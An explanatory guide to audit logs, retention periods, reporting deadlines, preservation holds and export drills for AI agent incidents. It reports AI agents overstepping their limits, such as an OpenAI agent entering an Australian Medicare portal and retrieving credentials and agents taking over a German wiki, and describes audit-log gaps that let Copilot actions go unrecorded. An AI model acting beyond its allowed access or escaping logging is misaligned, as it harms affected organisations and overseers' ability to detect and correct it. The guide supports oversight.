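A large software company's audit log can omit an AI agent's actions, though a customer might reasonably trust it over the agent's own record. In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio was testing a feature that relied on the Microsoft 365 audit log and found that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, sometimes read a file and returned information from it without the log showing the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that the discovery was accidental and that someone at another security company had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

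Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" and scheduled the full repair for 17 August. It applied the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and told the researcher it had no plans to notify them. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions no specific harm. But a company that searched its log for this period could wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to open a confidential file. Checking Copilot's reports against that log could also lead to a false accusation, because the log would not show a file access that Copilot had reported correctly.

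A related product had a similar problem weeks later. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes missing entries in the audit log of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers made a series of administrative changes to a test agent, waited 24 hours for the log to update, and compared it with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four types of event were missing. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four types appeared.

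In November, Datadog repeated the test and two of the four entries were missing again. In later tests, those entries appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. A single successful test after a repair would not have shown that entries were still sometimes missing.

Operators can use Datadog's method on any log they rely on. The shop could have a test agent issue a one-cent refund, request a refund above the limit and email an internal address. The shop would then look for each action in every record that should contain it. It should do this on a schedule and after software updates, and repeat each action, because some faults are intermittent. If a log loses one entry in ten at random, a single test action has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Ten actions raise the chance to 65%, and thirty raise it to 96%.

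## What must still exist when the request arrives

The shop can compare its agent's record with the payment service's list only while both exist. Most systems automatically delete log entries after a set number of days. The time allowed for legal reporting usually starts only when someone learns of the incident. A company can therefore meet every deadline and still have little to report, because its logs were deleted before anyone noticed a problem.

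### The Services Australia dates

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, which Services Australia runs. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

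Early reports dated the access to 18 June and OpenAI's email notice to 10 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the gap as 84 days. Using more exact times from documents later tabled in parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and the email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, which is a gap of just under 83 days. The 84-day figure apparently counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

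Suppose the portal's server logged the agent's visit. The table uses Australian dates and three hypothetical retention periods.

| Date | What happened | 30-day log | 90-day log | 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 30 days left | 90 days left | 180 days left |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | Deleted on 19 July | 36 days left | 126 days left |
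| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Deleted | 7 days left | 97 days left |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | Deleted | 6 days left | 96 days left |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | Deleted | 2 days left | 92 days left |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | Deleted | Deleted on 17 September | 88 days left |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | Deleted | Deleted | 83 days left |

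The agency would have saved the 90-day log if it had stopped deletion as soon as its staff read the email, but would have lost it by waiting for approval from the Prime Minister's office. The 30-day log had expired more than three weeks before 12 August, so nothing the agency did in September could have saved it.

A log has to last until someone discovers the incident, the log's owner hears about it, and the owner stops deletion. In this case, those steps took 54, 29 and 5 days, a total of 88, if the agency waited until it had confirmed the vulnerability. The time can be much shorter. In a UK AI Security Institute test described by Infosecurity Magazine, monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

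Services Australia needs the portal's own log to check OpenAI's differing accounts of what the model accessed. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but the later statement quoted by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

OpenAI could look back so far, across billions of training and evaluation runs, because it had kept its records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Australian breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. An operator's retention period therefore also protects outsiders who don't yet know that its agent has affected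 them.

### Who must report, and how soon

Several laws could apply to an incident involving an agent, depending on who runs it and what it affects.

| Rule and start date | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Time limit | What to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73; takes effect with the high-risk rules in 2027 and 2028 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national market surveillance authority | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | An incident report, which may be incomplete at first |
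| EU AI Act, Article 55; 2 August 2025 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Awareness of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures |
| GDPR, Article 33; 25 May 2018 | The organisation in charge of the personal data, to a data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The type of breach, people and records affected, likely consequences and remedies |
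| NIS2, Article 23; 18 October 2024, through national laws | Operators in essential and important sectors, to a national cybersecurity authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, then one month for a final report | First the suspected cause, later the severity, root cause and remedies |
| DORA, Article 19; 17 January 2025 | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Classifying a technology incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 after awareness; follow-ups after 72 hours and a month | An initial, an intermediate and a final report |
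| California's SB 53; 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| New York's RAISE Act; 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to the state | Determining that a safety incident occurred | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |

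The provider's deadline under Article 73 can start before the provider knows about the incident. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* counts the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If a customer investigates for a week before telling the provider, the provider may have only eight days left. Fifteen days is the outer limit, because the report is due immediately once the provider has established a likely causal link. Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives a two-day limit for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

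Under the same article, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who immediately replaces the agent's instructions could breach this rule, although a saved configuration snapshot would limit the harm to the evidence.

The 2026 amendment to the Act appears not to have changed Article 73, which is not among the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, according to its *AI Act* (2025).

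Providers of general-purpose models already have a duty to report incidents. Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. These deadlines come from the code of practice that accompanies Article 55, not from the article itself. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that took over a German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

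Fortune also wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. That was probably right for the wiki and the Australian portal, even though SB 53 was already in force. A "critical safety incident" under that law involves deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Reading a health agency's internal files does not obviously qualify.

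Article 73 and the two American laws also require the developer to report to an authority, but not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. That organisation may hold the log that expires first. If a 72-hour rule had required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by 15 August, the agency would have had 33 days left to save a log kept for 90 days.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. European law already allows partial reports. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation can report what it knows within 72 hours and send the rest later.

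The GDPR would matter most to the refund shop. If its agent emailed customer A's complaint to customer B, the shop would have 72 hours from learning of the mistake to decide whether it posed a risk and, if so, report it. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2, but these were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

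### Duties to keep logs

The AI Act divides the duty to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs, which Article 12 covers, between the provider that makes the system and the deployer that uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for the deployer. If an agent runs entirely on a customer's machines, the customer may hold all the logs.

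These duties share Article 12's postponed start dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules apply to systems in the first group that are already on the market only if they are substantially modified. Older systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

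Ben, a writer at Grepture, which sells software for keeping such logs, points out that a company that switches on six-month retention in December 2027 can't recover earlier events. It won't have a full six months of logs until June 2028.

Two standards should eventually make the logging duty more specific, but companies cannot yet rely on either. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, entered its final ballot stage on 28 August 2026. The European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-1, which would help companies show compliance with the Act. They listed it as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao reports both dates but could not read either text. The lack of finished standards was one of the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

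### What survives by default

A company that has never chosen a retention period has usually accepted its suppliers' defaults. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives a default of 30 days for OpenAI's API. The other figures below are the defaults in the cloud companies' documentation as of 2025. Suppliers change these periods, so an operator should check its own contract and settings and note the date.

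| Record | Default retention | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's copy of API prompts and replies | 30 days, or none under a zero-retention contract | What the harness did with the reply |
| Amazon CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Who read or changed individual stored files |
| Microsoft Azure activity log | 90 days | Most activity inside applications and databases |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, standard version | 180 days | The text of Copilot prompts |
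| Google Cloud log of administrative changes | 400 days | Who read the data |
| Google Cloud log of data access | 30 days | Most services, until the customer switches it on |

Long retention for one kind of event can hide missing records of another. A company might correctly say that its Google Cloud audit log goes back more than a year and still have no record of an agent reading a customer file last week.

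Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store the customer's prompts and replies. Companies ask for this to protect confidential text, and it removes one copy that an attacker could steal. It also means that nobody can check the harness's log against the provider's copy, which is the check Dai and colleagues made. The operator then has to save its own copy of the traffic, preferably through a proxy that the harness doesn't control.

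Darinor recommends saving the model's full input just before the harness sends it, because that is the only moment when all its parts exist in one place. If storage is limited, the operator should save retrieved documents and memory entries first, because they may disappear after the run.

The records needed to interpret a log entry also have to be kept for as long as the entry itself. If the shop keeps log entries for three years but deletes old configuration files after one, the hash in a two-year-old entry will refer to a file that no longer exists. The same applies to the list that links "staff-17" to a person, the measurements of clock differences, and the keys that decrypt stored text.

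The shop could base its longest retention period on how long customers have to bring a claim. In Germany, for example, most contract claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose, so a customer could still dispute a January refund almost four years later. The shop might keep the call entries that long, but photographs and full emails for only a year unless a customer complains.

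### Stopping deletion

A preservation hold is an order to stop the routine deletion of records that someone may need as evidence. The organisation's own lawyers usually issue it. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the company permanently loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, the court can order a remedy. The court must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before it can tell a jury to presume they were unfavourable.

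Outsiders can trigger a hold too. American investigators can require communications and cloud providers to preserve stored records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90 while they seek a court order. In the EU, a customer who needs personal data for a legal claim can ask a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. A lawyer's letter has less force than a court order, but a recipient will find it hard to argue later that they didn't expect a dispute.

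In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no outputs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

A hold has to cover software as well as staff, because software does most of the deleting. The shop's hold on customer D's case has to cover the jobs that remove old log files, the storage rules that delete objects by age, and the program that removes a container when a session ends. It also has to cover any process that destroys encryption keys, or the preserved text will become unreadable. The shop has to send written requests to the payment company, the mail service and the model provider. It cannot enforce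 these requests unless its contracts oblige the suppliers to comply, so it should negotiate that duty in advance.

Each hold needs a record of who issued it, when, what it covers and when each system complied. Without this, a later reader can't tell whether missing entries expired before or after the hold.

### What to capture first

Companies often don't know which records they have to preserve. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue investigates incidents involving shadow AI, AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. In a July 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she describes asking companies for logs and hearing three days later, a delay as long as the entire GDPR reporting period, that they couldn't find them. Other companies discovered that they had never stored logs they thought they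 had, or had not been recording certain events.

Wityak's first request is to secure the device the employee used, because any further use may overwrite evidence in its memory. The firewall's records of connections to AI services are the logs most likely to be gone already, and they are often the clearest evidence of what left the company and when. RFC 3227, an IETF guideline from 2002, gives similar general advice to collect the evidence that changes fastest first.

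For the refund agent, the order might be as follows:

| Order | Evidence | What destroys it | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the running harness | A restart, or continued work | Pause the machine and copy its memory |
| 2 | Temporary files and log entries not yet forwarded | Removal of the container | Copy the container's disk |
| 3 | Firewall and proxy logs | Newer entries, sometimes within days | Copy the relevant hours |
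| 4 | The model provider's copy | The provider's 30-day limit | Send the request identifiers and ask for preservation |
| 5 | Payment and mail logs | The suppliers' own deletion rules | Send a written request |
| 6 | Cloud and workplace audit logs | Default limits of 30 to 400 days | Export them or extend the period |
| 7 | Central agent record, configuration files and anchors | The shop's own deletion jobs | Copy them to separate storage |

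Before any of this, someone should switch off the shop's automatic deletion. This may take only a few minutes and protects several of these records. A colleague can copy the memory at the same time.

If the agent is still paying refunds, the shop should first stop it. Shutting down the machine would erase its memory, so the shop should revoke the agent's access to the payment service and then pause the machine. It should log this change in access, or a later reader may mistake the resulting failed payments for part of the incident.

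The shop can check in advance whether it has each record in the table by asking the person responsible to produce one entry from last month. If it decides not to keep something, such as firewall logs older than 30 days, Wityak advises writing down the reason, what protects the company in the meantime, and when it will reconsider. She has seen companies run into trouble with both regulators and insurers because they documented the need for a control but never introduced it.

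### Keeping less while keeping enough

The GDPR requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A hold doesn't suspend these duties. The law does allow an organisation to refuse an erasure request if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, so the shop could keep customer D's complaint while the dispute lasts, but the dispute wouldn't justify keeping every customer's emails.

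The shop can limit the hold to the payment records, the texts about order D, the configuration in force and the session that contains call 12. It should store the copies separately and restrict who can read them. The session also includes three other customers. Their call entries help show that the log is in sequence, but their photographs and emails can expire as usual.

If the shop suspects that its agent mishandles every timeout, it needs a wider hold that covers the call entries and payouts for all refunds that timed out. Even then, it can probably leave out most customer messages. A lawyer should review the scope as the facts become clearer, and also at fixed intervals, because staff tend to forget old holds. When the dispute ends, the shop should record who lifted the hold and restart the deletion jobs, including for records that passed their normal expiry date during the hold.

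## Producing an export within hours and testing that it works

Stopping deletion preserves the shop's records, but they are still scattered across its own servers and those of its suppliers. An outside reader needs a set of files they can open, check and understand without the shop's help. Suppose that in mid-November a consumer regulator gives the shop 24 hours to hand over every refund its agent attempted from 10 September to 3 November. If the shop runs a thousand sessions a day, with 22 log entries each, it will have about 1.2 million entries for those 55 days.

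### The steps in order

| Step | Who does it | Usual cause of delay | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorize | Lawyer or named deputy | Nobody with authority is at work | Staff send data without written approval |
| 2. Freeze | Head of operations | Suppliers answer slowly | The same query returns a different count an hour later |
| 3. Scope | Lawyer and the agent's developer | The request is vague | The recipient asks for records the package lacks |
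| 4. Extract | Log administrator | Rate limits and missing permissions | The count stops at a round number |
| 5. Verify | A second engineer | The holder of the anchors doesn't reply | A sequence number is missing or a hash differs |
| 6. Redact | Privacy officer and reviewers | Too many texts need reading | A customer's name remains, or a necessary field has gone |
| 7. Package | Agent's developer | Nobody has written down what the fields mean | A stranger can't interpret the files |
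| 8. Hand over | Lawyer | The recipient can't accept large files | The recipient computes a different hash |
| 9. Log the handover | Lawyer | Staff stop working once the files have gone | Nobody knows later which version the recipient has |

In a small organization one person may fill several of these roles, but the engineer who verifies the export should not be the person who extracted it.

Before approving the request, the lawyer should check that it is genuine, for example by calling the regulator on its published number. Criminals have obtained customer data with forged official requests. The shop also needs a deputy with the same authority to approve requests. If the request arrives at 6 p.m. and nobody can approve it until 9 the next morning, 15 of the 24 hours have gone.

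Freezing the records requires an end point as well as a preservation hold, because the log keeps growing while the administrator copies it. Some entries also arrive late. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes for Amazon's cloud activity log, but doesn't guarantee it. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists delays of a couple of minutes for events from its Gemini assistant and a couple of hours for login tokens, and warns that in rare cases an event may never appear. These delays hardly matter for refunds that are two weeks old, but for an incident from the same morning, the administrator should repeat the query later and compare the counts.

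The scope should be as specific as one of Zhao's auditable claims. For example, "every refund" could mean only the payouts, while "every refund the agent attempted" also covers calls 6 and 7, which the policy and the approver stopped.

Redaction comes after verification because the hashes cover the original entries. Blacking out a name breaks a hash chain, as erasure does, unless the shop built the chain from separate hashes of the entries. With a chain built that way, the shop can supply the entry's original hash along with the redacted text, and the rest of the chain still verifies. The reader can't verify the visible part of the redacted entry unless the shop also hashed each field separately.

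The log of the handover should list the recipient, the time, the files and their hashes. A supplier may keep a second record of the export. For example, Anthropic's service for retrieving an organisation's Claude records logs every access and the access key used.

### Where the hours go

The agent's log holds 1.2 million entries, and a separate store holds 300 GB of emails, photographs and tool results. A search program flags 2,000 texts that may contain personal data, and a person has to look at each one.

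| Work | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the entries at 60 requests a minute | 1,200 requests for 1,000 entries each | 20 minutes |
| Extract the entries at 10 requests a minute | The same 1,200 requests | 2 hours |
| Copy the texts and photographs | 300 GB at 50 MB a second | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Review the flagged texts | 2,000 texts at 30 seconds each | 16 hours 40 minutes for one person |

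Review takes longer than extraction, even at the slower extraction speed. It would take ten reviewers to finish in the time the computers need to copy the files. Thirty seconds per text may be optimistic. At two minutes each, the same texts would take almost 67 person-hours.

Suppose the extraction takes two hours, with the file copy running alongside it, and the seven steps other than extraction and redaction take 3 hours 45 minutes in total. With one reviewer, the whole export takes 22 hours 25 minutes, which meets the deadline only if that person works without sleep. With four reviewers, it takes 9 hours 55 minutes.

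The shop can do more about this beforehand than on the day. Its call entries contain customer numbers instead of names, so most entries need no individual review. It can also leave photographs out of the first delivery if the regulator mainly wants to know which refunds went through. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends saving query templates in advance, so that nobody has to write a search during an incident.

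The same guidance recommends removing personal data before a log entry reaches storage. That would shorten the review, but the shop could never restore a detail that later turned out to matter, such as the address the agent emailed. It is safer to keep customers' texts in the separate store and redact them once the shop knows who is asking.

Old records may delay the start of extraction. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a log as "searchable" if staff can use it immediately and "retrievable" if they first have to prepare it, for example by moving it out of an archive. Federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Amazon's cheapest archive storage can take 12 hours to return a file, which is half the shop's deadline.

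### What the log services allow

An export that includes suppliers' logs can run only as fast as the suppliers allow. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* describes the limits of its Activity Feed, which lists events such as new chats in an organisation that uses Claude. GitHub's *Using the audit log API for your enterprise* describes the limits on retrieving audit logs from GitHub, a site where companies store software code. AWS limits lookups in CloudTrail, its activity log, and Microsoft caps the number of records in each export from its audit log. The table applies these limits to 1.2 million events.

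| Service | Limit | Minimum for 1.2 million events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Activity Feed | 5,000 events a page, 600 requests a minute | 240 requests, 24 seconds |
| CloudTrail lookups | 50 events a reply, 2 requests a second | 24,000 requests, 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Enterprise audit log on GitHub | 100 events a page, 1,750 requests an hour | 12,000 requests, about 6 hours 50 minutes |
| Microsoft 365 audit export | 50,000 records, or 100,000 with the premium version | 24 or 12 separate exports |

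Real exports take longer. These services often put a marker in each reply that the next request has to include, so a program must wait for one page before asking for the next. In *Lookup API's request response time is too high for region us-east-1*, a developer reports an average wait of 3.9 seconds for a CloudTrail lookup in that region. At that speed, 24,000 requests made one after another would take 26 hours. Splitting the period into parts and fetching them in parallel helps, but only up to the limit of two requests a second. Other programs may also use up the allowance. Anthropic applies its limit of 600 requests a minute to the whole organisation, so a monitoring tool can slow down an urgent export.

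Copying files is often faster than querying a service. If a company has set CloudTrail to save its logs in the company's own storage, the administrator can copy them from there. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that events in these files appear in no specific order, so the administrator has to sort them before looking for gaps.

Missing records are harder to notice than a slow service. When a search finds more records than Microsoft's cap of 50,000, the exported file omits some. An administrator who gets exactly 50,000 rows should suspect this and split the period into shorter exports.

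The cap isn't always so easy to recognise. Practical 365's *Returning Limited Search Results Might Catch You Out* describes a Microsoft audit search that its author had used for years and that suddenly stopped returning more than 120 events, although it asked for up to 5,000 and the organisation generated a few thousand a day. Duplicates can also hide missing records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Updated to Make Large Searches Easier to Manage* (2026) reports a May 2026 test that fetched 54,127 records, of which 48,541 were unique. Someone who expected 50,000 records and checked only the first number would have thought the export complete.

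The same article reports that Microsoft changed a count in its search results from the expected total to a running count, so an old script that relies on it may stop early or report the wrong total. A new field shows whether more records remain. The article explains this field correctly in one place and backwards in another, which suggests that an administrator under pressure could easily misread it.

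Opening the file in Excel can also leave out data. Microsoft explains how to use Excel to split each record's details into columns, but Excel creates those columns based on the first 1,000 rows. If the first refusal with a reason code is in row 1,400, the reason codes may get no column. The original file still contains them, so the package should include it as well as the spreadsheet.

Anthropic's Activity Feed doesn't return a total count or a checksum. To document that an export is complete, Anthropic advises logging the starting point, the last event's identifier, the number of records, the time and the identifier of the final request. For chain of custody, it recommends storing the source, the query and a hash of each record. These notes show that the export program reached the end of what the service returned, but not that the service had recorded everything.

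An export shows only some of its gaps. If part of an agent's session has passed its retention limit, Anthropic's service returns a placeholder with the reason. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement don't appear in the list, according to Anthropic's documentation. The Russian edition of Anthropic's reference page *Получение сообщений локального сеанса* adds that a program reading a transcript has to start again if its marker is more than 24 hours old.

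The shop can avoid most of these problems by copying suppliers' logs into its own archive every hour. OpenAI's business customers can download fixed log files that each cover a set period, with a delay of minutes, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. Customers can't wait until a dispute begins to copy the logs, because Fivetran's data-transfer product can fetch only the last 30 days of several of them, according to its documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*. The archive should hold the original files, because analysis programs often shorten or reformat events as they load them, and the altered version may otherwise become the only copy.

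### What goes into the package

The refund shop could arrange its files like this:

```
refund-export-2026-11-17/
  README.txt       the request, the scope, who prepared the files
  entries/         original log entries, including refused,
                   failed and unfinished calls
  configuration/   every manifest in force and the files it lists
  downstream/      payouts, approvals and emails from other logs
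  texts/           customers' messages and photographs, redacted
  hashes/          hashes of all files, the chain, copies of anchors
  VERIFY.txt       how to check the hashes, step by step
  fields.csv       the meaning and unit of every field
  times.txt        time zones and measured clock differences
  gaps.csv         missing records and redactions, with reasons
```

The verification instructions should work with common software, since a reader who doubts the shop will also doubt a checking program the shop wrote. They should give the expected result for one entry as a worked example and explain how to get the anchor directly from whoever holds it.

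A field dictionary prevents misreadings that hashes can't detect. The shop stores amounts in cents, so a reader who takes 6000 for euros will think customer D received €6,000 instead of €60. The dictionary should also explain how each system records time. GitHub counts milliseconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, so it would write the time of call 12 as 1793715605120. The requested period also includes 25 October, when clocks in Paris repeated an hour, so if the approval tool logs local time, the notes must explain how to tell the two hours apart.

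The list of gaps should include everything the shop knows is missing, even if it looks bad, because a regulator that finds an undeclared gap will reasonably wonder what else the shop left out. For example, the shop might report that the proxy restarted on 4 October and logged no model traffic for 15 minutes, and that reviewers hid the names in 1,340 emails. For each item, the shop should state whether another copy exists and whether the regulator can ask to see it.

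Two recent lists of evidence for agent incidents can help check that the package covers enough. SC Media lists the prompt and context, the available tools, the actions, the chain of delegated authority, the downstream effects and the configuration. The downstream folder should include, for instance, a return label and a stock order that a refund might automatically trigger. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)* adds the agent's autonomy, both as designed and in practice. A saved "always allow" setting, for instance, may have given the agent more freedom than the shop's rules suggest.

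### How courts and auditors accept the records

In American federal courts, a party offering computer records used to need a witness who could explain how the system worked. Two rules that took effect on 1 December 2017 allow a written certificate instead. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system that "produces an accurate result". Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives examples including data from an app and a security system's log of people entering and leaving. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy (quoted in JD Supra's *The New Rules of Federal Evidence*), which usually means comparing hashes.

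The shop would probably want both certificates. The developer who maintains the harness could describe how it writes entries and how the shop tests it. The administrator could certify that the exported files have the same hashes as the originals. A qualified person has to sign each certificate, and the shop must give the other side reasonable written notice and let it inspect the records. The shop can draft both certificates in advance and add the dates and hashes later.

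The committee that drafted the rules wanted to save the cost and inconvenience of calling a witness, according to the note in a copy from the Colorado Judicial Branch. A certificate therefore replaces only testimony about authenticity. The opponent can still object that an entry just repeats what a customer told the agent, or argue that the log omits calls. A developer who knows that the harness drops rejected calls, as SWE-agent does, also can't honestly certify its log as an "accurate" record of every attempt. Regularly comparing the log with the payment company's list would give the developer better grounds for signing.

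Judges in many European countries weigh evidence freely and don't require such a certificate, but the same facts about the system and the copy help to persuade them.

AS 1105, the US evidence standard, requires financial auditors to test whether information a company produces itself is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. An auditor may therefore ask to see the query, watch the administrator run it, and compare the number of rows with another source. A screenshot of a spreadsheet with 50,000 rows would not be enough, because Microsoft's cap may have cut the export off at that number.

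### Delivering in stages

If the shop sent the agent's own record within an hour and treated the job as done, the regulator would read that call 12 timed out with an unknown effect and might tell customer D that no refund had arrived. The payment company's list would correct the mistake, but only after the regulator had passed it on. However, the regulator can't warn customers or ask for missing records while the shop waits for every photograph to be ready.

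Several deliveries, each with a clear label, avoid most of both problems. For a 24-hour deadline the stages could be:

| Stage | Due after | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | Call entries without customers' texts, configuration, hashes, anchors and a first list of gaps |
| 2 | 12 hours | Payouts and approvals matched to the calls, with texts about disputed refunds |
| 3 | 24 hours | All remaining texts within the scope, after review |

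Staged delivery lets a dishonest operator see how the regulator reacts to the first files before deciding what to put in the later ones. The shop can rule this out by building a hash tree over the whole frozen collection and handing over the root with stage 1. If it then changes or replaces an email before stage 3, the hashes won't match. The regulator would have to inspect the original of a redacted email to check its hash.

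Later files should add to the earlier ones and never silently replace them. If the shop finds an error in stage 1, it should send a correction that names the faulty file, and leave that file in place. Each stage should list what is still to come, so that the regulator doesn't conclude that something missing from stage 1 never happened.

An export may need separate stages for different readers. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in an initial incident report and giving investigators fuller logs if the case needs more work. The outside evaluator METR also received transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in stages.

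### Designing the drill

A shop that has never tried an export doesn't know whether it can meet the deadline. A realistic drill starts with an unannounced request on an ordinary working day. Only the lawyer and an outside verifier, such as the shop's auditor, know it is a test.

In the weeks before the test, the verifier arranges 60 known actions and keeps the list outside the shop. Of these, 20 are successful small refunds to test accounts, 12 exceed the refund limit, 8 are declined by a member of staff, 6 are malformed, 6 are retries, and 8 time out. The verifier can't rely on a language model to request a 260 euro refund on command, so in these sessions a program supplies prewritten tool calls in place of the model's replies, and the harness handles them like any others.

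The eight timeouts have to be set up in advance. In four of them, a program between the harness and the payment company lets a one-cent refund through but withholds the reply. In the other four, it blocks the request. The team must match the timeouts correctly with the payment company's list to tell the two groups apart.

If an export loses one entry in twenty at random, a test with 60 actions has about a 95% chance of revealing the loss. Losses caused by a cap aren't random, so the verifier should place some actions on the first and last days of the period. After the drill, the shop should note in the log which actions were tests, or a later reader may mistake them for real refunds.

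The usual log administrator must not help with the test, so that it exposes permissions that only one person has. Anthropic, for example, lets only an organisation's owners export its standard audit logs. It emails the download link to the owner who requested the export, and the link expires after 24 hours. A deputy without an owner's account can't start an export, and can't collect one that an absent owner requested without access to that owner's email.

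The test should also include an unavailable system, such as the payment company's website. A good team delivers the agent's record on time, lists the missing payouts as a gap and adds them later, rather than waiting for the website or sending a package that doesn't mention payouts.

The verifier receives only the package. If the verifier has to ask what a field means, the documentation has failed, even if answering takes only a minute.

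| Measure | Pass mark for a 24-hour deadline |
|---|---|
| Time to first usable extract | 6 hours, when the verifier has opened it and found a named call |
| Time to complete package | 18 hours |
| Seeded actions recovered | All 60, unless the list of gaps explains a missing one |
| Seeded actions correctly matched with other logs | At least 57 of 60, with the rest marked as unresolved and none matched wrongly |
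| Verification | The verifier reproduces every hash and reaches the anchor without help |
| Personal details planted in customers' messages | None visible after redaction |

The 18-hour target leaves a quarter of the deadline for repeating a failed step. For a 72-hour deadline, the same proportions would give 18 hours for the first extract and 54 for the complete package. No study has tested these targets, so the shop should adjust them after its first attempt. It should also time each of the nine steps, because the team can't tell from a 30-hour total whether it needs more reviewers or a second person with authority to approve.

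Smaller tests can run between the full drills. SC Media proposes a two-minute test in which someone picks any credential an agent is using and produces the complete chain of authority back to a person. The shop could run a similar test each week by picking a random refund and finding its log entry, approver and payout.

### Evidence on real performance

No published trial appears to have measured how long a company takes to export an agent's logs under a deadline and how many entries are missing. The closest evidence comes from audits of whether US federal agencies keep adequate logs.

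In 2021 the White House told agencies to reach its highest logging level by August 2023. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline. Of those 20, 17 were still at the lowest level, tier 0, and three were at tier 1, according to slides on the audit published by the National Academies. All 23 had substantially completed the preparation steps in the government's incident-response playbook, so an organisation can evidently have a plan for responding to incidents but lack the logs to carry it out.

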